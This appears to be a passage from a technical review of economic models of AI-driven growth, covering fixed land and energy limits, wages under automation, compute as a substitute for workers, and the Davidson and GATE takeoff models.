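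| Machines, relative to the start | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Land's share if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 79 | 17 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 708 | 20 | 98% |

A low share of income today therefore does not guarantee a low share later. Land is cheap relative to output now because the economy has few machines per acre. With a thousand times as many machines per acre, nearly all income goes to landowners, because an extra machine adds almost nothing to output without more land to put it on. The ceiling on output is 20 times the starting level at σ = 0.5, 3.6 times at σ = 0.3 and more than 1,000 times at σ = 0.7.

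Near the ceiling, output can grow only as fast as A. Putting A·F in place of Y in the research equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda+\phi}$$

An explosion now requires λ + φ to exceed one. If λ is 1 and φ is −2, the sum is −1, so growth fades even though machines make all the goods and do all the research.

Trammell and Korinek reply that this would happen late. Growth keeps speeding up until land's share reaches the threshold of about one third. In the example, that happens when there are 9.5 times as many machines as at the start. Output is then 6.7 times its starting level, multiplied by the factor by which A has grown.

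Trammell and Korinek also cite studies of energy and other resources that find an elasticity well below one over short periods and a much higher one over long periods. A factory can't run its furnace on less gas tomorrow, but it can replace it with a more efficient one within ten years. They infer from this that the resource share has stayed low only because people kept inventing ways to use resources more efficiently.

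Resource-saving innovation is also the usual answer to warnings about limits to growth. When land or fuel becomes more expensive, finding ways to use less of it becomes more profitable. Eden and Kuruc (2023), in an earlier edition of their paper, weigh a similar trade-off for human populations, in which more people share the same resources but also have more ideas. Their calibration suggests that a larger population raises income per person in the long run.

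I think this answer is good for an economy growing 3 percent a year and weaker for one growing 30 percent.

The supply of the resource is fixed, so to keep its share constant, output per unit of the resource has to grow as fast as the economy. Automated researchers might manage a tenfold speedup, but the equation for A already includes their work. Near the ceiling, A is output per unit of land, and with a φ of −2, the difficulty of improving it grows faster than research spending.

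### Room for more land, energy and minerals

Land is the clearest case of a fixed stock. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. That leaves room for a 67-fold expansion, which they round to two orders of magnitude. Much of the remaining land is farmland or forest, so less of it is usable unless farms need less space, but factories and data centers can fit more floor space on the same land by adding floors.

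Energy is different because people can increase the supply by building power plants, up to a physical limit. Erdil and Besiroglu give two estimates of how far energy use could rise before it matched the sunlight reaching the earth: 10,000-fold and about 1,000-fold. Trammell and Korinek put the figure at more than 5,000-fold.

Suppose output grows by 30 percent a year, Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth, and energy use rises in proportion. Energy use then increases 1,000-fold in 26 years and 10,000-fold in 35, so a tenfold higher limit allows only about nine more years of growth. A hundredfold increase, roughly their limit for land, takes about 18 years. They conclude that these limits leave room for explosive growth if the transition to full automation takes 20 years or less. By the same arithmetic, such growth couldn't last much longer than a generation without large gains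 in efficiency.

The speed at which people can build power plants and factories may limit growth before the supply of sunlight does. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained growth of around 10 percent a year and briefly reached about 15 percent. They consider double that peak, about 30 percent, feasible with AI's help, and calculate that investment delays of a few years would reduce growth only slightly. But China could adopt technology and buy equipment that already existed elsewhere, while a world economy growing at 30 percent would have to develop and build everything itself.

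Minerals can be depleted, but many, such as copper, can also be recycled, unlike oil that has been burned. Trammell and Korinek add that rare-earth metals occur in low concentrations throughout the earth's crust, so they shouldn't hold back growth permanently as long as there is enough energy to mine and refine them. In the long run, the supply of metals therefore depends largely on the supply of energy, though in the short run a lack of mines can also limit it.

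Erdil and Besiroglu use history to estimate the chance of an unforeseen bottleneck. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since agriculture began, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, population growth. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40 percent chance of another before growth speeds up tenfold, though one event is very little to base a probability on. After considering land, energy and capital directly, they lower their estimate to between 10 and 33 percent.

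### What natural laws rule out

Aghion and colleagues give generating power as an example of an essential task that even a superintelligence may be unable to improve much. Computers have become about 10¹¹ times as fast since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient. Carnot's theorem limits how much of the heat in a plant can become useful work. If a plant already converts half of its fuel's energy into electricity, no invention can more than double the electricity it gets from the same fuel. Aghion and colleagues suggest that productivity in physical tasks might therefore have a firm maximum.

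Growth eventually stops if land is fixed and A has a maximum. Once A stops rising, each additional machine adds less to output than the one before, until all saving goes into replacing worn-out machines. Either limit alone would not stop growth, because the economy could keep adding machines if land were not a constraint, and a rising A could sustain growth on fixed land. With the saving and depreciation rates from the first table, no further rise in A and a land share of 20 percent, output would stop growing at 16 times its starting level.

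With a share of 5 percent, the same calculation gives output of about 500,000 times the starting level, which is a reason to distrust the Cobb-Douglas function at such extremes. Even if energy use rose 10,000-fold, each unit of energy would have to produce 50 times as much as it does now. That may be possible for some tasks, but machines can't replace energy without limit, so the elasticity of substitution has to fall below one at some point.

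Erdil and Besiroglu accept that physical limits will eventually end growth, but consider them too distant to matter this century. By their estimate, the laws of physics would allow computers on Earth to run 10¹⁷ virtual workers, about ten million times the present population. If each worker used as much energy as a person does today, Earth could still support 1,000 to 10,000 times the present population. They put the chance that physical limits prevent explosive growth at 1 to 10 percent. Their argument is convincing about the laws of physics, but it doesn't establish how close engineers can get to those limits.

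### Wages when people and machines share the land

In the standard model with only capital and labor, adding machines never lowers the average wage. It can do so when production also requires a fixed factor such as land, because machines then take up land that workers could otherwise use.

Suppose a robot that does exactly one worker's job costs $100,000, and savers want a return of 10 percent a year. Ignoring wear, the worker can't earn more than $10,000 a year, or firms would buy the robot instead. Then the robot's price falls to $50,000. If production doesn't need land, the robot still produces $10,000 a year, so the return on robots doubles and the wage stays the same. If production does need land, people keep building robots until so many share the fixed supply of land that the return falls back to 10 percent. Each robot then earns $5,000 a year, and so does the worker.

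Trammell and Korinek find that if technology improves workers and machines equally, wages stagnate in the long run. If it improves machines alone, wages rise only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is below 1/(1−α), where 1−α is the land share. This threshold is 20 for a land share of 5 percent and 5 for a share of 20 percent, so wages fall only if machines are very close substitutes for workers, though full automation may well make them so.

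In Hanson's model, once machine workers appear, wages fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years, and could drop below what a person needs to survive. But if customers insist on human service for some things, such as childcare or live sports, human labor is scarce in the same way that land is. If people's share of income then settles at 5 percent, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages rise with output.

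Hanson notes that even if wages fall, the incomes of people who own capital can rise quickly. Landowners also gain. If land's share of income stays constant, rents grow as fast as output, so at 40 percent annual growth they double about every two years. A tenant on a constant wage would soon be unable to pay the rent, while someone who owned a home and some shares would become rich.

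## Computing power as the worker on automated tasks

In the models described so far, capital could be anything from a loom to a robot. Models of AI assume that the capital doing cognitive tasks is computing power, or compute. A law firm that automates contract review rents time on chips in a data center instead of installing a machine. The equations stay the same, but engineers can measure compute in operations per second, so a modeler can estimate how many workers it replaces.

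### Training compute and runtime compute

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, and then run it to do work. *GATE* (2025), the paper on Epoch AI's takeoff model, treats training as a fixed cost, because people can copy a trained model as often as they like. Runtime compute is a recurring cost, because the model has to perform additional operations for each contract it reviews.

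In the task framework, more training raises β, the share of tasks AI can do, while runtime compute replaces capital, K, as the input that does them. The amount of runtime compute limits how much work AI gets done, so a model that could do every task but ran on a single chip would hardly affect GDP.

The same chips can often both train an AI system and run it. A training run that takes 10²⁷ operations over 100 days uses chips that perform about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. If matching one worker takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, those chips can do the work of about 116,000 people as soon as training ends.

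### From operations to workers

The number of worker-equivalents on task i is

$$N_i = \frac{E\,Q_i}{m_i}$$

Q_i is the number of operations per second that chips perform on task i. E is algorithmic efficiency, which starts at 1 and doubles when better software does the same work with half the operations. m_i is the number of operations per second that today's software needs to match one worker on the task.

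Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, puts the economy's peak computing capacity at 10²¹ operations per second. If matching one worker takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, for example, that capacity could do the work of a million workers. The table varies the number of operations per second needed to match a worker. It calculates costs from *GATE*'s figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, about 10¹⁵ operations per second for $30,000, and assumes that interest, wear and electricity cost 40 percent of the purchase price each year.

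| Operations per second to match one worker | Worker-equivalents | Compute cost of each per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 10 million | $1,200 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 million | $12,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | 100,000 | $120,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | $12 million |

These numbers are rough. A chip can run 168 hours a week, about four times as long as an employee works, but it rarely reaches its rated speed.

The requirement is far more uncertain. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, but the brain is a poor guide to how much computation an individual task needs. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, point out that a computer adds two numbers in one operation, while a brain probably needs the equivalent of billions. Vision feels effortless to people but takes a computer a great deal of computation. A count of "AI workers" therefore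 means little unless it specifies which tasks they do.

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) divide the number of tokens (pieces of text) that AI systems process in a day by the number that a person effectively processes while reading, thinking and writing, instead of using the brain comparison. In their abstract, they refer to tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. The forum post *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* calls the number of tokens per unit of useful work a poorly measured variable. It suggests tracking whether a human workday's worth of output still takes between a few million and a few tens of millions of tokens. The estimated number of workers varies about tenfold across that range.

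### More training or more thinking

Developers can sometimes get a hard task done without a larger training run by using more compute when the model runs. The model might write out intermediate steps, or produce many answers and select the best one. According to *GATE*, which relies on a 2023 analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson, 10 to 100 times as much runtime compute can replace a tenfold increase in training compute. Most individual techniques reach their limit at about that point. The analysis predates the reasoning models that companies began to release in 2024, so the limits may have changed since.

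The choice depends on how much of the work people want done. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁷ operations can do a task using 10¹⁵ operations per second for each worker-equivalent, and the developer has a model trained with 10²⁶ operations that needs ten times as much runtime compute. The larger training run then saves compute overall if the task needs more than about 3,200 worker-equivalents for a year. If the smaller model needs 100 times as much runtime compute, the threshold falls to about 290.

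AI may therefore be able to do a task long before there is enough computing power to do much of it. If the newly trained model in the earlier example needs 100 times as many operations for the hardest tasks, the same chips replace about 1,200 people on those tasks instead of 116,000.

### Dividing a fixed stock among tasks

At any moment, the economy has a limited number of chips to divide among tasks and training. As with the machines in Zeira's model, the best division is one where moving a chip to another task would not raise output.

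When all tasks have the same compute requirement, this spreads the compute evenly across them. When requirements differ, the amount of work done on a task is proportional to m_i^{−σ}, and the compute it receives is proportional to m_i^{1−σ}. With σ at 0.5, a task that needs 100 times as much compute per worker gets 10 times as much compute, and a tenth as much work is done on it. For example, if 10²¹ operations per second are split between a task that needs 10¹⁴ per worker and one that needs 10¹⁶, the first gets about 900,000 worker-equivalents and the second about 90,000.

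When chips are scarce, people also keep doing some tasks that AI can do. Suppose the economy needs 5 million workers at a task that pays $40,000 a year, and AI can now do it, but there are only enough chips to replace 1 million of them. People still do the other 4 million jobs. Firms compete for the chips until an AI worker costs as much as a human one. If each chip does the work of one person, a chip that costs $30,000 to buy earns its owner $40,000 a year before electricity costs.

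Such returns attract investment. Korinek and Suh model the case where chips are useful only for the newly automated tasks. At first, all investment goes into chips, which gradually replace the people at those tasks, and wages fall as the displaced workers crowd into other work. Once no people are left at those tasks, further chips make the remaining human work more valuable, so wages rise again. The return on chips keeps falling until it equals the return on other capital. Very high profits on chips may therefore be temporary, although they add that the adjustment could take a long time.

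It could take especially long where machines start out very expensive. *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's chapter by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), cites a study of tasks that computer vision can already do. The study found that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation fell by half every year. Twenty years of halving would cut the cost about a millionfold, so the result can't hold for tasks where machines are already close to competitive.

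### The wage ceiling

If a unit of compute costs R a year, replacing one worker at task i costs R·m_i/E. No firm will pay a person more than that for the same work, so

$$w \le \frac{R\,m_i}{E}$$

Zeira's adoption condition implies that a worker can earn no more for a task than it would cost to have computers do it. If matching a bookkeeper takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, she can earn at most $12,000 a year for bookkeeping, based on the last column of the earlier table.

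Someone who can do several tasks will choose the one that pays best. If the bookkeeper can also advise clients, and matching her at that takes 10¹⁶ operations per second, the ceiling on her pay is $120,000. If AI can't do one of her tasks, the cost of compute sets no ceiling on her pay, though other displaced workers may compete for the same job.

The wage can also be below the ceiling, in which case firms have no reason to automate the task. The ceiling depends on the price of compute, which is high while chips are scarce. In the example with 5 million workers, the ceiling equals the $40,000 that people already earn, so it lowers their wage only as investors add chips and R falls.

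### Korinek and Suh: how complex human work can get

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below an automation index, which rises exponentially over time, much as the speed of computer chips has. Innovation doesn't add new tasks, because Korinek and Suh define tasks as very small steps. Prompt engineering, for example, combines existing steps such as writing down a request and judging the answer.

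Their central question is whether the complexity of human work has an upper limit. The human brain's finite computing capacity suggests that it does, in which case machines can eventually do every task. If there is no limit, the index never covers every task. Society could create the same situation by reserving some jobs for people, such as those of judges or priests.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios with σ = 0.5. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task people can. They take their two dates for AGI from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that it might be 5 to 20 years away.

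| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks a year | Grow by about 2% a year, roughly with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then a slow remainder | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

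In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year. The wage falls by almost two thirds, from about 1.4 to 0.5 in the model's units.

Wages collapse before full automation because there is too little capital for all the tasks machines can do. Firms then put people back on some of the automated tasks, where a worker is worth no more than a unit of capital. This happens once capital per automated task falls below labor per manual task. With ten units of capital per worker, it happens when machines can do 91 percent of tasks, whatever the value of σ.

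More capital pushes this point back, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, capital can grow by 18 percent a year in the long run. If complexity has no upper limit, their formulas give these results:

| Remaining tasks automated per year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
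| More than 18% | 0%, after a collapse |

Faster automation helps workers until the rate of automation reaches 9 percent a year, and hurts them beyond that. The March 2024 version of the paper states that labor's share of income approaches one when the rate is between 9 and 18 percent. This must be an error, because wages grow more slowly than output in that range, so labor's share must fall toward zero.

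A government could hold automation to the speed that is best for wages. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would have to start slowing automation after 14 years. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually almost all of what it could have produced.

### Restrepo: wages tied to the cost of compute

Pascual Restrepo, Acemoglu's co-author in the work on new tasks, assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all work with a finite amount of compute, and that compute grows without limit. He then asks which work the economy would automate.

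The answer depends on whether the work is a bottleneck. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth requires its quantity or its marginal value to grow without limit. Restrepo suggests energy production, farming and scientific research as examples. Other work is supplementary, perhaps including hospitality, crafts and academic economics. His definition of bottlenecks covers more than weak links. In a CES function, every task is a bottleneck at any finite σ, because the marginal value of a task in fixed supply rises without limit as the others grow.

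All bottleneck work ends up automated, because if only people did it, its value would keep rising until firms found it worthwhile to use compute. People may still work alongside AI at these tasks, or do supplementary work that isn't worth the compute.

Once compute does all of the bottleneck work, a worker contributes as much as the compute she saves. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

$$Y = A\,(Q + H)$$

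Q is total compute and H is the compute needed to replace all workers. Each worker earns A times the compute needed to replace her at the most demanding task she can do. People in supplementary work that stays with humans earn less than this ceiling, since firms would otherwise automate their work.

Wages therefore stop growing while output keeps rising with Q. Cheaper chips don't lower wages, for the same reason that a cheaper robot didn't in the example without land. When chips get cheaper, a unit of compute still produces A, so its owner earns a higher return. The dollar ceilings in the earlier table would fall with chip prices only if that return stayed constant.

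Labor's share of income is H/(Q + H), which goes to zero as compute grows, though not necessarily soon. If replacing each of 8 billion people takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, labor's share falls to 1 percent when the economy has about 800,000 times as much compute as Restrepo estimates it has today.

Restrepo also shows that total wages can't end up below those in an economy without AI. Workers could always set up a zone without it and produce what they did before, so a competitive market has to pay them at least as much. This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh because the starting points differ. Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute, while in Korinek and Suh's simulations machines already do 61 percent of tasks. In their model, the wage after full automation is exactly what it would be if machines did nothing. Thompson and colleagues similarly object that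 it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation.

The path there depends on whether compute or algorithms are in short supply. If compute is scarce, automation is gradual and total wages rise throughout. If algorithms are scarce, each breakthrough automates tasks suddenly, and workers lose their scarcity premium as soon as their last protected task is automated. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, because compute requirements differ so much between tasks.

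### If compute stops growing

Restrepo finds that growth doesn't explode even if AI does all the research. With φ at −2, output grows a third faster than compute, so 30 percent growth in compute gives 40 percent growth in output. But he assumes compute grows at a constant rate. If people instead buy compute out of rising output, the equations are those of an economy where machines make all the goods and do all the research, and they lead to a singularity.

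Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing so fast. The yearly improvement in microprocessors fell from 52 percent around 2000 to 4 percent in 2015–2018, though graphics chips have kept improving for longer. Without better chips or algorithms, more compute means proportionally more spending. A fully automated economy could afford this as long as a chip produced clearly more than it cost to replace. But in an economy that still depends on labor, compute could stop growing before full automation.

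Scarce materials also change the results for wages. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor with a 10 percent share of income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labor is no longer scarce after 25 years. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument about a zone without AI also fails in this case, because workers there would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy.

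### Whether physical work counts

Korinek and Suh argue that computation is also a major obstacle to automating physical work, because walking and seeing require so much of it. Restrepo assumes that AI can control whatever machinery is needed, and treats Q as a bundle of compute and energy where necessary. But a robot's body also costs money. If the body costs $100,000, and interest and wear come to 20 percent a year, replacing a mover with a robot costs at least $20,000 a year, even if compute is free.

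The wage results are very different if compute can do only cognitive work. The table shows the average wage, relative to its starting level, if cognitive work becomes free and everyone who did it moves to physical jobs, as in the earlier calculation based on Jones and Tonetti's figures.

| σ | Capital fixed | After capital has adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | unchanged | 4 times |

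The last column assumes that investors add machines and buildings until the return on them is back at its original level. Workers then gain a great deal, because they still do tasks that every product needs. If robots could do those tasks as well, the wage ceiling would apply to everyone.

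## How takeoff models build tasks into production

In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, machines take over tasks on a schedule the modeler picks in advance. Takeoff models replace this schedule with a feedback loop. Spending on chips and research lets developers train AI that can do more tasks, this automation raises output, and part of that output pays for more chips and research. Tom Davidson's 2023 model and Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model both work this way, but their bottlenecks arise in different places.

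### From 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them

In his *Takeoff speeds report* (Open Philanthropy, 2023), Davidson asks how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably reorganize their work around the AI within a year if they made it a priority.

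Cognitive tasks include everything that someone could do remotely, as well as what the brain does in a manual job, such as when a plumber looks at a leak and decides what to do about it. The model has no physical labor. People do the cognitive tasks, and physical capital does the rest.

### One equation for goods, chips and software

In the simpler of two versions, Davidson writes output as

$$Y = K^{\alpha}\left(L^{1-\beta}\,Q^{\beta}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

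K is physical capital, L is the number of workers, and Q is the effective compute that runs AI systems. β is the share of cognitive tasks that AI does. The part in brackets is total cognitive work, given by Zeira's Cobb-Douglas function with compute in place of machines.

Davidson uses this equation for goods production, chip research and AI software research. Each sector has its own workers, compute and value of α. The last column of the table shows how much doubling compute adds to output once AI does all the cognitive tasks.

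| Sector | Share of physical capital (α) | Gain from twice the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | 0.5 | 41% |
| Chip research | 0.3 | 62% |
| Software research | 0 | 100% |

The 0.5 for goods is a rough guess. Labor earns about half of world income, and Davidson counts all of it as pay for cognitive work. He concedes that 0.5 is too high for the world economy but considers it more relevant to the chip industry, which he cares more about.

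In the two research sectors, Y is research input. Each time cumulative input doubles, efficiency doubles r times. If λ is 1, r equals 1/(1−φ). Davidson estimates r at 5.2 for chips, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.8. Bloom and colleagues' figures on chip density imply the same value of φ.

For software, Davidson uses an r of 1.25, which is a much less certain estimate. Data on image recognition gave him about 2.5. He halved it because the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra argued that researchers improve faster on a benchmark they can test against constantly than on something nobody has built yet. When r is above one, better software can keep speeding up its own improvement on a fixed stock of chips. A second halving would have put r below that threshold. In his simulations, Davidson varies r from 0.8 to 5.

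He also applies a penalty for parallel research, which plays the role of λ. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)*, a forum discussion, points out that the penalty's name suggests duplicated effort, but the formula applies the penalty to the whole output of each research sector. It therefore applies to research by AI as much as to research by people.

### When AI takes over a task

In the model, AI takes over a task once someone has trained a large enough AI system and there is enough runtime compute to replace everyone who does the task.

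For the training condition, Davidson starts from Cotra's "biological anchors" framework, which estimates how much compute it would take to train AI that can do everything people can. In one of his examples, training AI to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks takes 10³¹ effective operations, 50 percent takes 10³⁴, and 100 percent takes 10³⁶. He calls the ratio between the 100 percent and 20 percent requirements, here a factor of 100,000, the effective FLOP gap. He fills in the other percentages with a method he describes as "pretty hacky".

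In this example, each tenfold increase in training compute automates another 10 percent of tasks at first, but another 25 percent toward the end, so the last tasks would be automated fastest. If they turn out to be the hardest, as seems likely, the end of the transition would take longer than the example suggests.

Runtime requirements vary less than training requirements. Davidson's central estimate per worker replaced is 10¹⁵ effective operations per second at the 20 percent level and 10¹⁷ for the hardest tasks. The range is narrower because a model that takes ten times as much compute to run typically takes about 100 times as much to train. Training on longer tasks also increases training compute but not runtime compute.

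The runtime condition is another form of Zeira's adoption condition. AI has to do at least as much of the task as people did before, and at that point workers are worth more elsewhere. This condition rarely delays automation in the simulations. Chips that perform 10³¹ operations in four months could replace nearly a billion workers if each replacement takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, so AI usually takes over a task as soon as someone can train a system to do it.

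### One year in the model

The year below begins with AI doing 20 percent of cognitive tasks. It uses the training requirements from the example above and Davidson's estimates for the period after "wake-up", his term for the point when investors and governments recognize how much AI could be worth.

| What changes during the year | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| World spending on AI computing | 1.25 |
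| Share of computing that goes to the largest training run | 2.1 |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.26 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.36 |
| Effective compute in the largest training run | 4.5 |

A 4.5-fold increase is about two thirds of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so the share of tasks that AI can do rises from 20 to about 27 percent.

Meanwhile, the effective compute available for running AI roughly doubles, because every row except the share going to training adds to it. The number of software researchers grows by 26 percent. With AI doing a fifth of the work, research input grows by about 40 percent instead of 26. The following year, with the same growth rates and 27 percent of tasks automated, research input would grow by 45 percent. These figures leave out the direct gain from handing tasks to AI and the rising share of compute that Davidson assigns to research.

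Better software immediately makes every existing chip more useful, while better chip designs help only once factories have made the new chips. Extra spending on chip research is also slow to speed up progress, because progress depends on total spending since research began, and one year's budget is a small part of that total. If research spending suddenly starts to grow by 17 percent a year, Davidson's central estimate, it takes more than ten years for computing power per dollar to improve at the new pace.

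World output also grows, and Davidson adds any acceleration in its growth to the growth in chip spending. In his simpler version, AI contributes about 8 percentage points to growth in this year. He assumes that automation speeds up chip production only as much as it speeds up the rest of the economy, which he considers conservative given how much people would pay for more chips.

AI contributes more to the growth of research input than additional people do once it does about 25 percent of the tasks. The corresponding figure for spending on chips is 45 percent. Bottlenecks would raise both figures somewhat.

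### What changing σ does to output

The simpler version makes physical capital too easy to replace. In that version, if AI did all cognitive tasks and the amount of cognitive work rose a thousandfold, output would rise 32-fold even with no new trucks or buildings.

According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the full simulation builds on Aghion, Jones and Jones and uses a CES function in each of the three sectors. Davidson reports that unlimited cognitive work then raises world output only about fourfold if capital and technology stay the same. If cognitive work and capital each start with half of income, this limit implies a ρ of −0.5, or a σ of two thirds.

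The table shows the effect of this one change. Capital stays fixed throughout.

| Cognitive work, relative to the start | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2/3 | Income share of cognitive work if σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 24% |
| 100 | 10 | 3.3 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 3.8 | 3% |
| Unlimited | no limit | 4 | 0% |

Davidson chose his values so that a lack of physical equipment would limit the production of goods much more than research. He did this because he imagined billions of copies of the smartest people running on computers at 100 times human speed, and thought they could speed up research a great deal but couldn't increase the supply of goods and services nearly as much using existing technology.

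The σ of two thirds rests on a sensible intuition rather than a measurement, though it falls within Oberfield and Raval's range of 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing. With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by only 35 percent.

The choice also affects when growth becomes explosive. In the simpler version, AI adds 30 percentage points to yearly growth once it does 60 percent of cognitive tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines passed 60 percent of all tasks in American business decades ago, yet growth did not speed up. These results are compatible because Davidson's figure assumes that effective compute grows 2.7-fold every year, far faster than any stock of machines grew in the twentieth century. But Davidson's figure also assumes that AI's share of income doesn't shrink as AI becomes plentiful. With σ at two thirds, that share does shrink,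 so the same growth in compute adds less to growth each year unless firms also build more physical capital.

The model constrains research less, perhaps too little. Davidson estimates that by the time AI can do every task, doubling the efficiency of AI software might take 4 million years of human research. A hundred million AI researchers would finish that in about two weeks, though he allows about a month. The *Takeoff speeds report* is inconsistent about what could slow them down. One passage says that the full model reserves a fixed fraction of research tasks for physical computing power, but a footnote to the estimate says that the simulation omits bottlenecks from experiments.

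In 2023, simulations using Davidson's parameters gave a median date of 2045 for AI that could do all cognitive tasks. In the runs where this happened before 2100, the median time from AI that could do 20 percent of these tasks to AI that could do all of them was 3.6 years. These results are not a current forecast.

### GATE puts the bottleneck among labor tasks

Epoch AI also combines tasks with a CES function, but uses it only for the work that people do today. In *GATE*, output is

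$$Y = A\,T^{1-\alpha-\mu}K^{\alpha}F^{\mu}, \qquad T = \left(\int_0^1 T_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

K is physical capital, F is a fixed factor such as land, and μ is the fixed factor's share of income. T combines all labor tasks, with σ below one. T_i is the number of people and "digital workers" doing task i. Digital workers, the worker-equivalents from the previous section, can do only tasks that AI has learned.

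In GATE, labor tasks are therefore complements to each other, but the elasticity of substitution between labor as a whole and capital is one. Suppose labor's exponent is 0.6 and AI can do every task. A thousand times as much work then raises output 63-fold with the same buildings and machines, whereas the limit in Davidson's model is fourfold. Modelers who worry about a shortage of factories will find GATE too optimistic after full automation. Before full automation, the tasks left to people can severely limit output in GATE too.

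Training compute determines how many tasks AI can do. Automation starts at one level of training compute, C₀, and is complete at a higher one, C₁. In between, the automation share is

$$\beta = \beta_0 + (1-\beta_0)\,\frac{\log (C/C_0)}{\log (C_1/C_0)}$$

C is the compute in the largest training run, adjusted upward because running a model for longer lets it do harder tasks. β₀ is the share of tasks automated at the start, which Epoch AI chooses so that spending on computing in the model matches actual spending. If β₀ is 10 percent, each tenfold increase in C automates another 18 percent of tasks when C₁ is 100,000 times C₀, and about 11 percent when C₁ is 100 million times C₀. Unlike in Davidson's example, each tenfold increase automates the same share of tasks until all of them are automated.

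Runtime compute determines how many digital workers each automated task gets. Tasks slightly beyond the largest training run need extra runtime compute per worker.

### Where displaced workers go

Users of GATE can choose between two extreme assumptions about workers whose tasks AI takes over. By default, these workers move immediately to the remaining tasks. In the alternative, each worker can do only one task and leaves the workforce when AI takes it over.

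With unlimited digital workers on the automated tasks, labor input (T) has the same ceiling as output in the Baumol example if workers move, and a much lower ceiling if they leave. The table uses σ = 0.5 and sets T to 1 before automation.

| Tasks automated | Highest T if workers move | Highest T if workers leave |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 80% | 25 | 5 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 |

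When workers can move between tasks, automating a task helps both because digital workers do it in abundance and because the people who used to do it can work on the remaining bottlenecks. The second benefit disappears if those people leave the workforce instead. Epoch AI nevertheless finds that the choice between these assumptions usually has only a modest effect on the path of growth, probably because the bottlenecks don't matter for long if AI soon learns the remaining tasks.

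In Davidson's model, workers whose tasks are automated move immediately to other tasks, so nobody is unemployed until AI can do every task. Davidson expects delays in reassigning workers to matter more in the wider economy than in AI research, where AI is more likely to take over parts of a job than a whole occupation.

### A planner with foresight

Davidson assumes a growth rate for investment after wake-up, while in GATE an imaginary planner chooses investment. The planner decides how much people consume and how much goes into chips, chip research, software research and other capital. It also divides compute between training and running AI, and workers among tasks. The planner's choices maximize the total value of people's consumption over all future years, with later consumption counting for less.

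Several constraints keep the planner from building everything at once. Expanding computing capacity faster raises the cost more than proportionally, partly because a chip factory takes around two years to build. About 30 percent of the computing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. The model also caps usable computing power at a level Epoch AI derives from the efficiency limit of today's type of chip and 1 percent of the sunlight that reaches the earth.

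GATE does not divide research into tasks. Its planner spends money on research, which improves chips and software with diminishing returns. AI therefore speeds up research only by making the economy richer. GATE differs greatly in this respect from the models of Aghion, Jones and Jones and of Davidson, in which AI systems do research themselves. Epoch AI argues that money is a reasonable measure of research input when labs can spend it on either people or AI, and that a user who expects people to remain a bottleneck can choose a lower λ.

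The planner also knows from the start how much compute full automation will take. Under an optional setting, the planner is instead uncertain, so it considers several possible paths, some of which stop short of full automation, and rules paths out as AI progresses. Another setting makes the planner undervalue research, as a company does when its competitors will copy its discoveries.

### What constant productivity does to the results

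GATE holds general productivity A constant. The model includes progress in chips and AI software, but no new medicines, materials or farming methods, whether discovered by people or AI. Without AI, output per person in the model would eventually stop growing.

Epoch AI left out such progress mostly for simplicity, and expects that including it would lead to even faster growth. If AI also raised A, many parameter values would produce a finite-time singularity, and a planner can't sensibly compare plans that all yield infinite consumption.

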